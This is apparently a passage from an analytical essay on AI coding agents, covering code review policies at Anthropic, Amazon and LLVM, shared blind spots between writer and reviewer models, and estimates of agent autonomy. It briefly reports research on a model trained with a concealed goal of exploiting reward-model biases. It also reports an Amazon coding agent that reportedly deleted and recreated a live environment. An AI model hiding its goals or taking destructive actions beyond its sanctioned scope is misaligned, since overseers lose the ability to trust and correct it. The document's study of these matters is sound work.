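The last reply is that an explanation can be useful even if it misreports where the code came from, as long as it correctly predicts what the code will do. The agent's explanation of `//` predicts that ratings of 5, 5 and 4 will give 4, because `//` rounds down and the average is about 4.67. The developer can run the function and see that it does. The explanation is equally useful whether the agent worked it out from the code or repeated a sentence from its training data.

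New inputs also show where an explanation fails. Suppose someone reuses the function to average two changes in temperature, −5 and −4. The exact average is −4.5. If `//` dropped the fraction, as the agent said, the result would be −4, but Python returns −5 because `//` rounds down. The agent was wrong about the operator, but its explanation gives the correct result for every possible list of ratings, so a developer who tested it only on ratings would never find the error.

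The same goes for explanations of the model itself. The explanation about carrying the 1 predicts every sum the model gets right, but it would predict the model's mistakes poorly. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85. If the model's rough estimate came out near 102 instead of 92, its two paths would together give 105, which forgetting to carry could never produce.

An explanation that predicts well gives developers most of what they need for debugging. They can use it to find a fault, repair it and tell a customer what went wrong. But it doesn't include the reason for the design, so they can't learn from it whether the owner wanted whole stars. It also doesn't make anyone responsible for the result.

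None of these replies explains where the code came from. The origin rarely matters for repairing one program, but it can matter for predicting what the model will write next. If `//` came from a tendency learned in training, the same fault probably exists in many other companies' software, whereas a pattern copied from an old file would affect only this shop. The shop's developer can search the project for `//` in either case, but the model's maker needs to know the origin to correct the model.

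Origin matters most if a model might be pursuing a goal that it doesn't reveal. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had deliberately given the hidden goal of exploiting known biases in the system that scores answers during training. Training had also penalised the model for mentioning those biases, so asking it about its motives was no use. Tracing was more useful, because a feature that represented the biases was active in all 100 of the short conversations the researchers tried, and suppressing features of this kind made the biased behaviour much rarer. But the researchers knew about the goal before they started looking, and someone checking an ordinary coding agent would not.

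## Who must answer for a change: review rules at Anthropic, Amazon and LLVM

Even when an agent explains its code well, there may be nobody responsible for it. Organisations usually assign responsibility through code review. Traditionally, a developer opens a pull request, a colleague reads it and asks questions, and the change is merged once the colleague approves. Both people are then responsible for the change.

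If an agent wrote the code, the developer who opened the pull request may know little more about it than the colleague reviewing it. Anthropic's Claude Code team has responded by using software to set how many people must approve each change. Amazon reportedly wanted senior engineers to sign off on junior engineers' AI-assisted work, though the company denies introducing such a rule. LLVM, an open-source compiler project, expects contributors to read anything AI wrote for them and to answer questions about it.

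### How a change gets into Claude Code

Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code's own code. In October, Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, described how the team copes with the volume. A typical change goes through these stages:

1. Before anyone opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests, the build and a linter, a tool that looks for common mistakes. A second agent then reviews the change without seeing the conversation that produced it.
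2. Automated checks run on every pull request, and a failure blocks the merge.
3. Several Claude agents look for bugs in parallel. Others vote on each finding, and the findings that survive appear in order of severity. A separate review covers security. Unresolved findings from either review also block the merge.
4. A classifier reads the change and decides whether it needs approval from nobody, one person or two.
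5. The checks run again on the latest version of the program with the change added.
6. The new code goes out behind a flag, a switch that can turn a feature off without a new release. Anthropic's staff use it first, then users who have chosen the latest version, and finally everyone else.
7. The author and the engineer on call watch for trouble. They can switch off the flag, repair the fault or revert the change, which means removing it again.

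The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. But according to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a person must always approve changes to some parts of the program, including billing, the automatic updater and the files that configure the checks. This rule applies whatever the classifier decides, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's.

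These exceptions matter because a dangerous change can look trivial. Horizon's pouch fault came from one wrong variable name, and a classifier could easily rate such a change as low risk. A rule requiring human review of every change to cash handling would have sent that line to a reviewer, though the reviewer might have missed the error too.

Anthropic now sells much of this process to other companies. Its *Claude Approvals* describes a policy file that sets how many people must approve changes to each part of a program, and where Claude may approve them. The shop from the first section could require two people for its pricing code and nobody for the wording of its help page. If several rules apply, the software follows the strictest. It reads the policy from code the team has already merged, so a pull request can't loosen the rules for its own approval. A related command, `/ship`, opens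 a pull request, fixes the review findings it considers valid and watches for further problems for up to seven days. It won't commit pending changes to certain files that set rules, so a developer has to commit those by hand (Osmani, 2026, *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*).

Anthropic has quickly loosened the limits on what Claude may approve. At the launch of its review agents, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* said they wouldn't approve pull requests because that was "still a human call". In July, Willison reported that people still reviewed critical changes to Claude Code, but that the team increasingly relied on automated review for the outer layers. By November, Claude could approve changes, in beta, for customers whose policy allowed it. Nothing forced Anthropic to keep a person in every approval, so confidence in its own product was enough for it to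 change the rule.

### "You land it, you own it"

The team's principle is "You land it, you own it", meaning that whoever merges a change is responsible for what it does. Saying that Claude wrote the code or that the automated review found nothing doesn't remove that responsibility. Machines now do most of the reading, so people may be responsible for code that no human has read.

Ownership in this sense is mainly a duty to monitor the code and fix it. It gives the author a reason to ask for good tests and to stay available after the release, but it doesn't give them an explanation of the code. The author may therefore have only part of what Feng and colleagues call control.

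It can also be unclear who "you" is. According to Willison, an integration called Claude Tag, which works from the chat service Slack, was landing 65% of the Claude Code team's product engineering pull requests by July. An agent can't bear consequences, so the owner has to be someone who asked for the change or approved it. Developers elsewhere disagree about which. A survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, asked who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports that 48% named the person who requested the change and 14% the person who approved it. The remaining 38% chose neither, so a company that automates all three steps would do well to name the owner beforehand. (Outsiders harmed by the software would generally pursue the company anyway.)

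### Fewer reverts per change

From June to September, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team later reverted fell by more than 40%. This is strong evidence against the prediction that quality would collapse once people stopped reading most of the code. But the total number of reverts may have gone up. Suppose the team merged 1,000 changes in June and reverted 5% of them, and that merges exactly doubled while the share fell by exactly 40%:

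$$1{,}000 \times 0.05 = 50 \qquad 2{,}000 \times 0.03 = 60$$

Users would then have met slightly more bad changes, though they would also have received twice as many changes in all.

The share of reverts is an imperfect measure of correctness. A team reverts a change only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides that removing the change is the best remedy. If the team switches off a flag or repairs the fault with another change, there may be no revert. The Dalmellington fault went unrecognised in Horizon for five years, and during that time the faulty code would have counted as a success on this measure.

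The figure also depends on how work is split into changes. An agent that splits one large change into five small ones lowers the share even if the same fault gets through. Unless the team counted only reverts within a fixed period, September's changes had less time than June's to cause trouble before Anthropic published its figures in mid-October. The models, the review agents and the release process probably all changed over those months too, so nobody can credit the fall to any one layer.

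Besides reverts, the team tracks the rate of incidents as a second warning sign, because saving time on review would be pointless if people then spent it repairing damage. According to paddo, the team also turns every past incident into a test case for its review agents and drops any change to the agents' instructions, tools or model that doesn't raise their score.

A comparison with other software would also be useful. Claude Code's developers can switch a feature off within minutes, and they notice many faults early because they use the program themselves. Developers of a hospital records system or a compiler have to get more right before release.

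### Review as a way to learn the program

Wang writes that code review serves both to find problems before release and to spread an understanding of the program across the team. Reverts measure only the first purpose, so a team could go a year without reverting a change while its cognitive debt grew.

The Claude Code team claims that nobody keeps a complete mental model of its codebase, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). That is true of most large programs, as Goedecke and Hartikainen agree. Whether people understand enough to guide the next change is a harder question. Anthropic's answer, described in its *Running an AI-native engineering org*, is for developers to work out what they need to know, such as who caused a regression or why the team made a decision, and ask Claude first. The team explains that finding a change's author no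 longer gets a developer very far, because Claude assisted with every pull request.

Asking Claude about code is riskier when the question is about a past decision than when it is about the code's behaviour. If the reason for a decision is in a pull request or a chat message, Claude can find it faster than a colleague could remember it. If nobody wrote the reason down, there may be no author who can correct a wrong answer.

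Traditional review may have spread less knowledge than its defenders remember, though. In *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, Cate (2026) used Claude to audit about 500 recent pull requests from a team whose open-source code she knew well. Of these, 92% had exactly one reviewer and 6% had none, so at most one colleague learned about most changes through review. Much of what reviewers raised was personal preference, and only half of them ever mentioned the architectural rule that came up most often.

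### The outages at Amazon

The facts of Amazon's case are harder to establish because the company disputes much of what newspapers reported. In the first incident, in mid-December 2025, a system used by Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers was down for 13 hours after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes, the Financial Times reported. The newspaper's sources said Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Standard.

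Amazon acknowledges an interruption but describes it as extremely limited. It affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending on AWS, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon blames "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company as saying that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the employee involved had broader permissions than expected.

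The two accounts are compatible. An agent can make a destructive choice because somebody has given it too much access, and a person with the same access could have made the same mistake. Amazon's remedy fits this reading, since the company introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems (the ones customers use), whether or not AI is involved.

The Financial Times also reported a second AI-related incident. Amazon called the claim that this incident had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in Amazon.

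In March 2026 Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that a document for a meeting on 10 March listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting, but the Financial Times saw both versions. In a note obtained by CNBC, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, conceded that good practices for using generative AI were not yet fully established and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

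Treadwell's plans included a rule that more senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers, according to an email that the Financial Times described and Fortune (2026) summarised.

Amazon replied on 11 March that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools, and that none had involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI. Amazon itself describes general peer review for production access as one of its rules, while the senior sign-off requirement comes from a press report that Amazon denies. The documents are internal, so outsiders can't tell whether managers planned the sign-off rule and dropped it, applied it only in one division, or never meant it as a requirement.

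If Amazon's account is right, reviewing AI-written code would not have prevented either the December interruption or the March incident that involved AI, because in December an agent acted directly on a live system and in March a person acted on an agent's advice. Rules about pull requests cover only one of the ways an agent can do damage. The deleted sentence suggested a broader problem with changes, and if that was right, senior review would have been more relevant.

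The reported rule has some merit because senior engineers, like group A in Naur's story, may notice when a change works but doesn't fit the system. It depends on who submits a change and how they made it, whereas Anthropic's classifier looks at what could go wrong. When nearly every change is AI-assisted, the rule requires seniors to check nearly all their juniors' work. Amazon also had fewer people to do the checking, after laying off about 14,000 corporate staff in October and another 16,000 in January. Several of its engineers blamed the job cuts for more urgent incidents, according to the newspaper's report, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*.

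### LLVM's rule for contributors

LLVM supplies parts for many compilers, including the standard one for Rust, so the new version of Bun is compiled using LLVM's code. Anyone may propose a change to LLVM, and reviewers often know nothing about the person who sent it.

In early 2026, LLVM adopted a policy that lets contributors use any AI tool as long as a person stays in the loop. Contributors must read and review all LLM-generated code and text before asking anyone else to look at it. They count as the authors and are fully accountable for the work. They should be confident enough in its quality to justify a reviewer's time, and should be able to answer questions about it during review. If a tool produced a substantial part of the contribution, they should label it, for example by naming the tool in the commit message.

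The policy therefore bans agents that act in the project's online spaces without a person's approval. It also bans AI reviewers that post comments nobody has checked. People may still choose to use a review tool that leaves them in charge. Claude Code's process, in which agents review every pull request and their findings can block a merge, would break LLVM's rules.

The policy is meant to protect maintainers' time, a reason that has little to do with opacity. Reviewing a change takes time and energy, but generating one now takes almost no effort. Someone who sends unread LLM output leaves maintainers to do the design and checking that the sender skipped. The policy calls this an "extractive contribution". Its golden rule is that a contribution should be worth more to the project than the time needed to review it. Before LLMs, reviewing even a poor patch could be worthwhile, because the patch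 also showed that somebody cared enough to write it and might keep contributing.

A second reason is that contributors need to learn. LLVM advises newcomers to start with small changes they can fully understand, and warns that passing a reviewer's comments to an LLM doesn't help anyone grow. It also bars AI tools from the issues that maintainers set aside as first tasks for beginners, because those issues are meant for practice.

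Better agents would weaken the first reason. If most generated patches were excellent and came with proofs or thorough tests, they might be well worth reviewing even if the sender knew nothing about them. The second reason would still hold, because a project that depends on volunteers needs people who can become its next maintainers. Neither reason requires an explanation of what happened inside the model.

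The duty to answer questions is hard to enforce, because when a maintainer asks why a patch changes a certain function, the contributor can paste the question into an LLM and send back a fluent reply. The rule works best on people who intend to follow it, and it gives maintainers grounds for turning away those who don't.

The Linux kernel project accepts AI-assisted patches, but only a person may add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the submitter has the right to contribute the code. That person must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it, and should name the tool in an "Assisted-by" line. Zig, the language that Bun left, bans LLMs from its issues, pull requests and discussions. Loris Cro of the Zig Software Foundation has defended the ban on the grounds that the project reviews newcomers' patches mainly in the hope that they will keep contributing.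 The ban also excludes good AI-written patches, and Zig can't reliably detect undisclosed LLM use.

### How much review people can do

All the rules that require people to read code become harder to follow as the amount of code grows. At Meta, the number of significant lines in each change that a person merged rose by 106% within a year, and the number of changes per developer per month rose by 51%. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, attributes more than 80% of the growth to agents. If both figures cover the same changes, each developer now produces about three times as much code for others to read ($2.06 \times 1.51 \approx 3.1$). The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours is falling, and reviewers in some large groups have thousands of changes waiting.

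Meta's response is a system called RADAR, which resembles Anthropic's tiers. A change by a bot must first satisfy fixed rules. A model trained on past changes then ranks it by how likely it is to cause an incident in production, an LLM reviews it, and further automated checks run before it merges. People review riskier changes. When Meta raised the cut-off from the 25th to the 50th percentile of predicted risk, the share of changes that RADAR could handle automatically rose to about 60%, according to *RADAR at Meta* (2026).

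By August, RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000. The merged changes were reverted about a third as often as other changes and led to production incidents a fiftieth as often. But RADAR selects changes because they look safe, so they should cause less trouble whoever reviews them. The results show that Meta can recognise a large class of changes that rarely need a human reviewer, but not that RADAR reviews better than people do. RADAR's developers also warn that less human review could reduce the transfer of knowledge, and want companies to monitor this.

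*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer did double, and the share that the firm later reverted didn't rise. The result fits Anthropic's figures and comes from researchers who don't sell the tools, though reverts have the same weaknesses as a measure here. Even if the share stays constant, doubling the pull requests also doubles the number of reverts.

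The LeadDev survey asked 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe how they cope with code review. Its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review, so it benefits if people believe human reviewers can't keep up. Of those surveyed, 45% called review capacity their biggest bottleneck, and more said review had slowed since they adopted AI (38%) than said it had sped up (25%).

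Of the respondents, 82% said developers at their organisation still review most or all AI-generated code by hand. Yet 58% said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and another 11% mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Many of these reviewers would struggle to answer a detailed question from an LLVM maintainer. Developers can therefore comply fully with a rule that a person must approve every change and still understand very little of the code.

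People also overlook a lot when they do read. Cate's audit began with 4,176 review comments that twelve reviewers on the team had written over about 20 months. Agents turned the problems those reviewers had raised into 57 checks and applied them to the recent pull requests. They found about 700 problems, 71% of which nobody had raised in review:

| Kind of problem | Raised by people or bots | Raised by people |
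|---|---|---|
| Matters of judgement, such as concurrency | 75% | 43% |
| Style | 32% | 22% |
| Missing tests | 14% | 9% |
| Faults that an automated check could find | 10% | 5% |

The agents could see the earlier review comments, which probably inflates the figure for judgement. Still, the pattern supports how Anthropic and Meta have divided the work, with machines doing the mechanical checks and people concentrating on the rest.

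Then Cate had Claude check whether the overlooked problems had caused any harm. Of the 345 problems it could trace, 20 were on lines that a later fix changed, compared with about 17 expected for similar new code. Most of what the reviewers missed had made no visible difference so far. The follow-up lasted two to 42 days, which is too short to reveal a design that makes changes harder a year later.

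### When the writer and the reviewer are the same model

If people can't read everything, agents have to review other agents' work. In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said their organisation relies on coding agents to review code that the same agents wrote. Claude Code's reviewers are also Claude, as they were in the Bun port, and paddo objects that they will share the blind spots of the Claude instance that wrote the code.

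A little probability shows why this matters. Suppose a reviewer misses one serious bug in five. If five reviewers err independently, the chance that all of them miss a given bug is

$$0.2^5 = 0.00032,$$

or about 1 in 3,000. Now suppose that half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot that all five share. Those bugs, 10% of the total, get past every reviewer, and adding a hundred more would not help. The vote on each finding doesn't help either, because voters can only reject what another agent has found. Voting reduces false alarms but can't recover a bug that nobody noticed.

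Engineers ran into this problem long before LLMs. In the 1970s and 1980s, some hoped to make critical systems safe by having separate teams write the same program and using the result that most versions agreed on. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in 1986. They had 27 students at two universities independently write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs.

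Six of the programs never failed, and most of the others failed on fewer than one input in a thousand. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to only about 130 such cases. On some inputs, as many as eight versions were wrong. The students hadn't copied from each other, but they had often made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

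Copies of one model have far more in common than 27 students do. In paddo's tests, models worked on real changes from a large codebase. On one change, Anthropic's Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed both every time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol left out the same instruction to users in all four of its runs, but Anthropic's Sonnet never left it out in 80 runs.

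The developer also looked at 51 cases from September and October in which another company's model reviewed a change after Claude had. In 45 of them, the second model found at least one bug that Claude confirmed, and in 29 it found a serious one. One serious bug could make the program count a refund twice after a payment timed out. Another let one user read another user's files. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong, so the extra reviews also created work.

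These are one person's logs, and paddo calls them a signal rather than a benchmark. The 44 serious bugs came from about ten changes, and a single large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 occasions. Some of the bugs entered the code between the two reviews, so Claude could not have caught them. The comparison also lacks a control, such as a second review by Claude, which might have found some of the same bugs because any reviewer can notice something new on another pass. The repeated failures in the tests are better evidence of a shared blind spot, because the same model had several attempts there.

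Using another company's model as the reviewer doesn't guarantee independence. On one of paddo's changes, no model from any company passed, and Knight and Leveson's students made some of the same mistakes even though they were different people. A human reviewer differs more from Claude than another LLM does, but is slower and also often misses problems. In Cate's audit, the typical reviewer raised about a fifth of the problems in the pull requests they read.

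Repeated review by the same reviewer can also go wrong. InfoQ reports that one Claude Code pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. The review agent now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. Anthropic's collection of past incidents should gradually expose some of its agents' shared blind spots, but a bug that no Claude reviewer can detect enters the collection only after it has caused an incident.

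## How much software work AI agents finish without help

If agents could not do software work, as the capability claim holds, people would have to step in on most tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates that when the company's researchers gave its agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% of them without help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

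### How OpenAI counted

These tasks weren't a prepared test. They were jobs that OpenAI's staff had handed to coding agents in the course of their work. An earlier report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) of 6 September, describes how the company produced its figures up to July:

1. OpenAI took sessions in which people in its research organisation used coding agents. These people include staff who build infrastructure or manage projects.
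2. A classifier, itself an AI agent, looked for evidence of how each task had turned out and judged whether the agent had succeeded.
3. OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed.
4. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

The November figures also use estimates of human effort rather than measured times, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports.

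Leaving out uncertain outcomes makes the argument harder to test, though it's sensible for most purposes. Step 1 predicts trouble on tasks where people find it hard to establish that a program does what they need, and this method is most likely to exclude those tasks.

An agent that doesn't finish a task alone may still succeed with a person's help. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes a 25% success rate on one kind of coding as failing 75% of the time, but some of those tasks may have succeeded after a person helped. OpenAI reported in September that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. If that were still true in October, the 35% that agents completed alone would be less than half of all successes, and the total success rate would be above 70%. The share needing help has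 probably fallen since, so the true total may be lower.

The rise since March also has two possible causes, which The Rundown AI mentions: the models improved, and researchers may have got better at choosing what to delegate. A change in the mix of tasks can have a large effect. Suppose agents complete 79% of one kind of task and 25% of another, and never improve. If the easier kind grows from 10% to 40% of the total, overall success rises from about 30% to 47%:

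$$0.1 \times 79 + 0.9 \times 25 = 30.4 \qquad 0.4 \times 79 + 0.6 \times 25 = 46.6$$

The mix of tasks could also have become harder, since people tend to give better agents harder work. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, found that the share of individual users who had asked for at least one task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this effect, because two three-hour tasks can differ a lot in difficulty. I think the doubling is good evidence that agents got better, but it is a poor measure of how much they improved.

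The 46% also covers only tasks that people chose to delegate. Very little of what agents wrote for OpenAI's researchers between January and August was high-level planning, so agents could complete every delegated task and still leave a large part of the job to people.

### Watching training runs and writing serving code

Success varied widely with the kind of work. In October, the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models. A training run is the long computation that sets a model's weights, and monitoring it means watching for crashes and odd measurements. Serving code runs the finished model for users and has to give the right output quickly on many machines.

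This only seems to fit the argument. A mistake in serving code can reach every user, but step 2 is about explanation. If agents can't explain what software does, they should struggle with monitoring, because someone has to find out why a run went wrong. Yet OpenAI reported in September that its staff found agents excellent at troubleshooting research infrastructure, and that one team had stopped holding its help sessions.

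The 79% could still overstate how well agents diagnose faults. If 70 of 100 runs go smoothly, an agent that always reports no fault will be right 70 times. A programmer who has to write new serving code can't succeed that often by giving the same answer every time.

Ease of checking doesn't explain the ranking well either. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically. Developers can also check much of what serving code does automatically, by comparing its outputs and speed with the old version's. Yet agents did badly on serving code, perhaps because it has to work with unusual hardware or a large existing system.

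The two categories differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to settle the question. In a better test, people would rate each task before an agent starts on how much harm an error would do, how easily someone could check the result, and whether the task calls for an explanation. Researchers could then compare success rates among tasks of equal length.

### METR's tests, from 2025 to 2026

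METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents on prepared tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), it timed skilled people on a set of tasks and defined a model's "50% time horizon" as the human time of the tasks that the model completes half the time. The chance of success falls as tasks get longer, roughly along the curve

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

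where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls. When $t = h$, the chance is one half. METR put o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, at around 110 minutes.

Fitting the same curve to OpenAI's two groups of tasks, taking their midpoints as 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives a horizon of about 50 minutes in March 2026 and a little over two hours in October. By this rough estimate from two points, agents in late 2026 had about the same unaided horizon on researchers' everyday tasks as o3 had on METR's tasks, even though o3 was a far weaker model.

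Everyday work is harder for AI agents to finish alone than METR's tasks are. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas a researcher may leave half the requirements unstated. People may also step in to save time, even when the agent would eventually have finished without help.

Automatic scoring can also overstate how much work agents finish. In 2025 METR had an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet work on real issues from open-source projects. It passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's staff read a sample of its changes and found none that could have been merged as it stood. The core code often worked, but the changes had other faults, such as missing tests or poor documentation. In a larger study in 2026, maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' changes that had passed the tests. Those agents dated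 from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments.

METR's best-known result, also from early 2025, comes from a randomised trial by Becker, Rush and colleagues with 16 experienced developers on large open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. The developers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

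A second round of the trial, which METR reported on in February 2026, did not repeat that slowdown. Developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, though neither result was statistically distinguishable from no effect. METR thought the results probably understated the benefit, because some developers didn't want to work without AI and so refused to take part or held back the tasks where it helped most.

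The developers' mistaken impression of their own speed still matters because companies often rely on such impressions. OpenAI surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent would hypothetically have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The respondents may be right, but the 2025 trial is a reason to want measurements as well.

Estimates of how much software work AI agents finish without help are becoming harder to make. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update from November, gives this difficulty as much prominence as the improvement in capabilities.

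### Who decides what

Google DeepMind's figures look much worse for automation than OpenAI's. In October it reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Anthropic has a third measure, which The Rundown AI describes. The companies counted different things:

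| Company | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delegated tasks of two to four hours that agents completed without intervention, October | 46% |
| Anthropic | Its AI research and development, weighted by human working time, that Claude led, August | 26% |
| Google DeepMind | Code changes that needed no human steering or contribution | about 12% |

"Leading" here means completing most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. Work that Claude led at Anthropic might count as steered at Google, so nobody can rank the three companies from these numbers.

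Steering an agent may take one sentence or a whole afternoon, and Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines what it involves. The company used Claude to analyse about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. For each session, a classifier listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as done. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. A typical session had about four exchanges.

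This explains how AI can write most of a company's code while people still steer most changes. In the shop, the owner would decide that orders over 100 get a discount, and Claude would decide where the rule goes and how to write it. It is less clear whether choosing between `>` and `>=` is a planning or an execution decision, and a user who leaves the choice to Claude may not notice they have delegated it.

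Knowing how to program made little difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs achieved "verified success" 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. A session counted as a verified success if the classifier judged it successful and found hard evidence, such as passing tests or committed code. Knowledge of the task mattered more. Novices at the task reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for other users.

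One of Anthropic's examples is an accountant who has never used Python but can tell Claude which rules a script must enforce and notices when it mishandles the end of the month. In Naur's terms, the accountant can relate the program to the world but can't read its text. This partly supports the claim about understanding. People who understand the problem get better results, but they don't need to understand the code.

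The study can't show that people have to make the planning decisions, because some users may simply prefer to make them. It also covers only interactive sessions, where a person is present, and leaves out the substantial amount of work agents do in automated runs. The classifier rated expertise from the same transcripts it used to rate success, so users may have been rated as more expert because their sessions went well.

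### More code, but few more releases

If agents complete more tasks, more finished software should reach users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity*.

A simple model shows that a gap of this size is unsurprising. Suppose coding takes up a share $f$ of the work behind a release. AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, which corresponds to a rise of 180%, and leaves everything else unchanged. The number of releases then grows by a factor of

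$$\frac{1}{(1 - f) + f/2.8}$$

which equals 1.3 when $f$ is about 0.36. That is well within the range of 9% to 61% that Narayanan and Kapoor cite for the time developers spend writing code. The model is crude, because 180% is the top of the range and more activity isn't the same as faster work. But it shows that releases could lag this far behind even if agents were excellent at coding.

Much of the remaining work may be review. Boonstra (2026), a software engineer at Google Cloud, writes that the bottleneck in a team of people and agents moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. She describes an enormous pull request that took days to build. Respondents to the LeadDev survey made similar complaints about review capacity. Integration is a separate problem, since changes that work alone may conflict when developers combine them.

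Weak demand is another explanation. Developers may be writing tools for themselves or adding features that few people want, and making code easier to write doesn't give users more time to try new programs. Each release may also contain more than it used to, so counting releases would understate the gain.

Each of these explanations predicts a different pattern. If review is the problem, finished changes should pile up unmerged, as they did at Bun over the summer. If integration is the problem, teams should merge changes but delay the release. If demand is weak, releases should rise while downloads stay flat, which is partly what Demirer and colleagues found.

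The same doubt applies to AI research. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in October. But METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The Rundown AI points out that METR's estimate didn't come from a controlled experiment, and that the gains may not carry over to research with less clear goals.

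### Three causes of the remaining human work

People may still be involved because agents make mistakes or get stuck, because someone has to check work that turns out to be right, or because an organisation wants a person to be responsible. All three look the same in figures such as Google's 88%, but they should respond to different changes:

| Cause | Human work should shrink when | It should change little when |
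|---|---|---|
| Limits of ability | A better model takes on the same tasks | Checking gets cheaper but the model stays the same |
| Cost of checking | Tests, proofs or review tools improve | A better model arrives but people check everything as before |
| Demand for a responsible person | A law, contract or company rule changes | Models and checks both improve |

(People also have to say what they want. But a shop owner has to do that for human developers too, so it is hardly a special obstacle to automation.)

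AI agents are clearly becoming more capable. A better choice of tasks is unlikely to explain all of the rise in OpenAI's unaided success rates, and agents in 2024 could not have ported Bun. Checking their work is also getting easier, but less evenly. Proofs now take much less effort to produce, but they verify only what the specification covers, and there is more to check as agents write more code.

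The demand for responsibility is the hardest to observe. In a preview index of public code on GitHub, Amplifying found no human reviewer for 54.5% of 268 merged pull requests by agents in the more significant projects. This suggests that many projects don't require a second person to review agents' changes. But whoever requested or merged a change may have read it, and may still be responsible for it.

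The causes also affect each other. When an agent rarely makes mistakes, people can check a sample of its work instead of all of it, and organisations may relax their rules, as Anthropic did when it let Claude approve some changes. If an organisation drops a rule once agents become reliable, the rule's real purpose was probably to catch errors, even if the organisation said it was for accountability.

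In an example that The Rundown AI takes from Anthropic, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. A log would show that a person took part but not why, so researchers would need to record the reason. The engineer might have found a mistake, spent an hour confirming that there was none, or approved the repair at once because company policy required someone to sign off.

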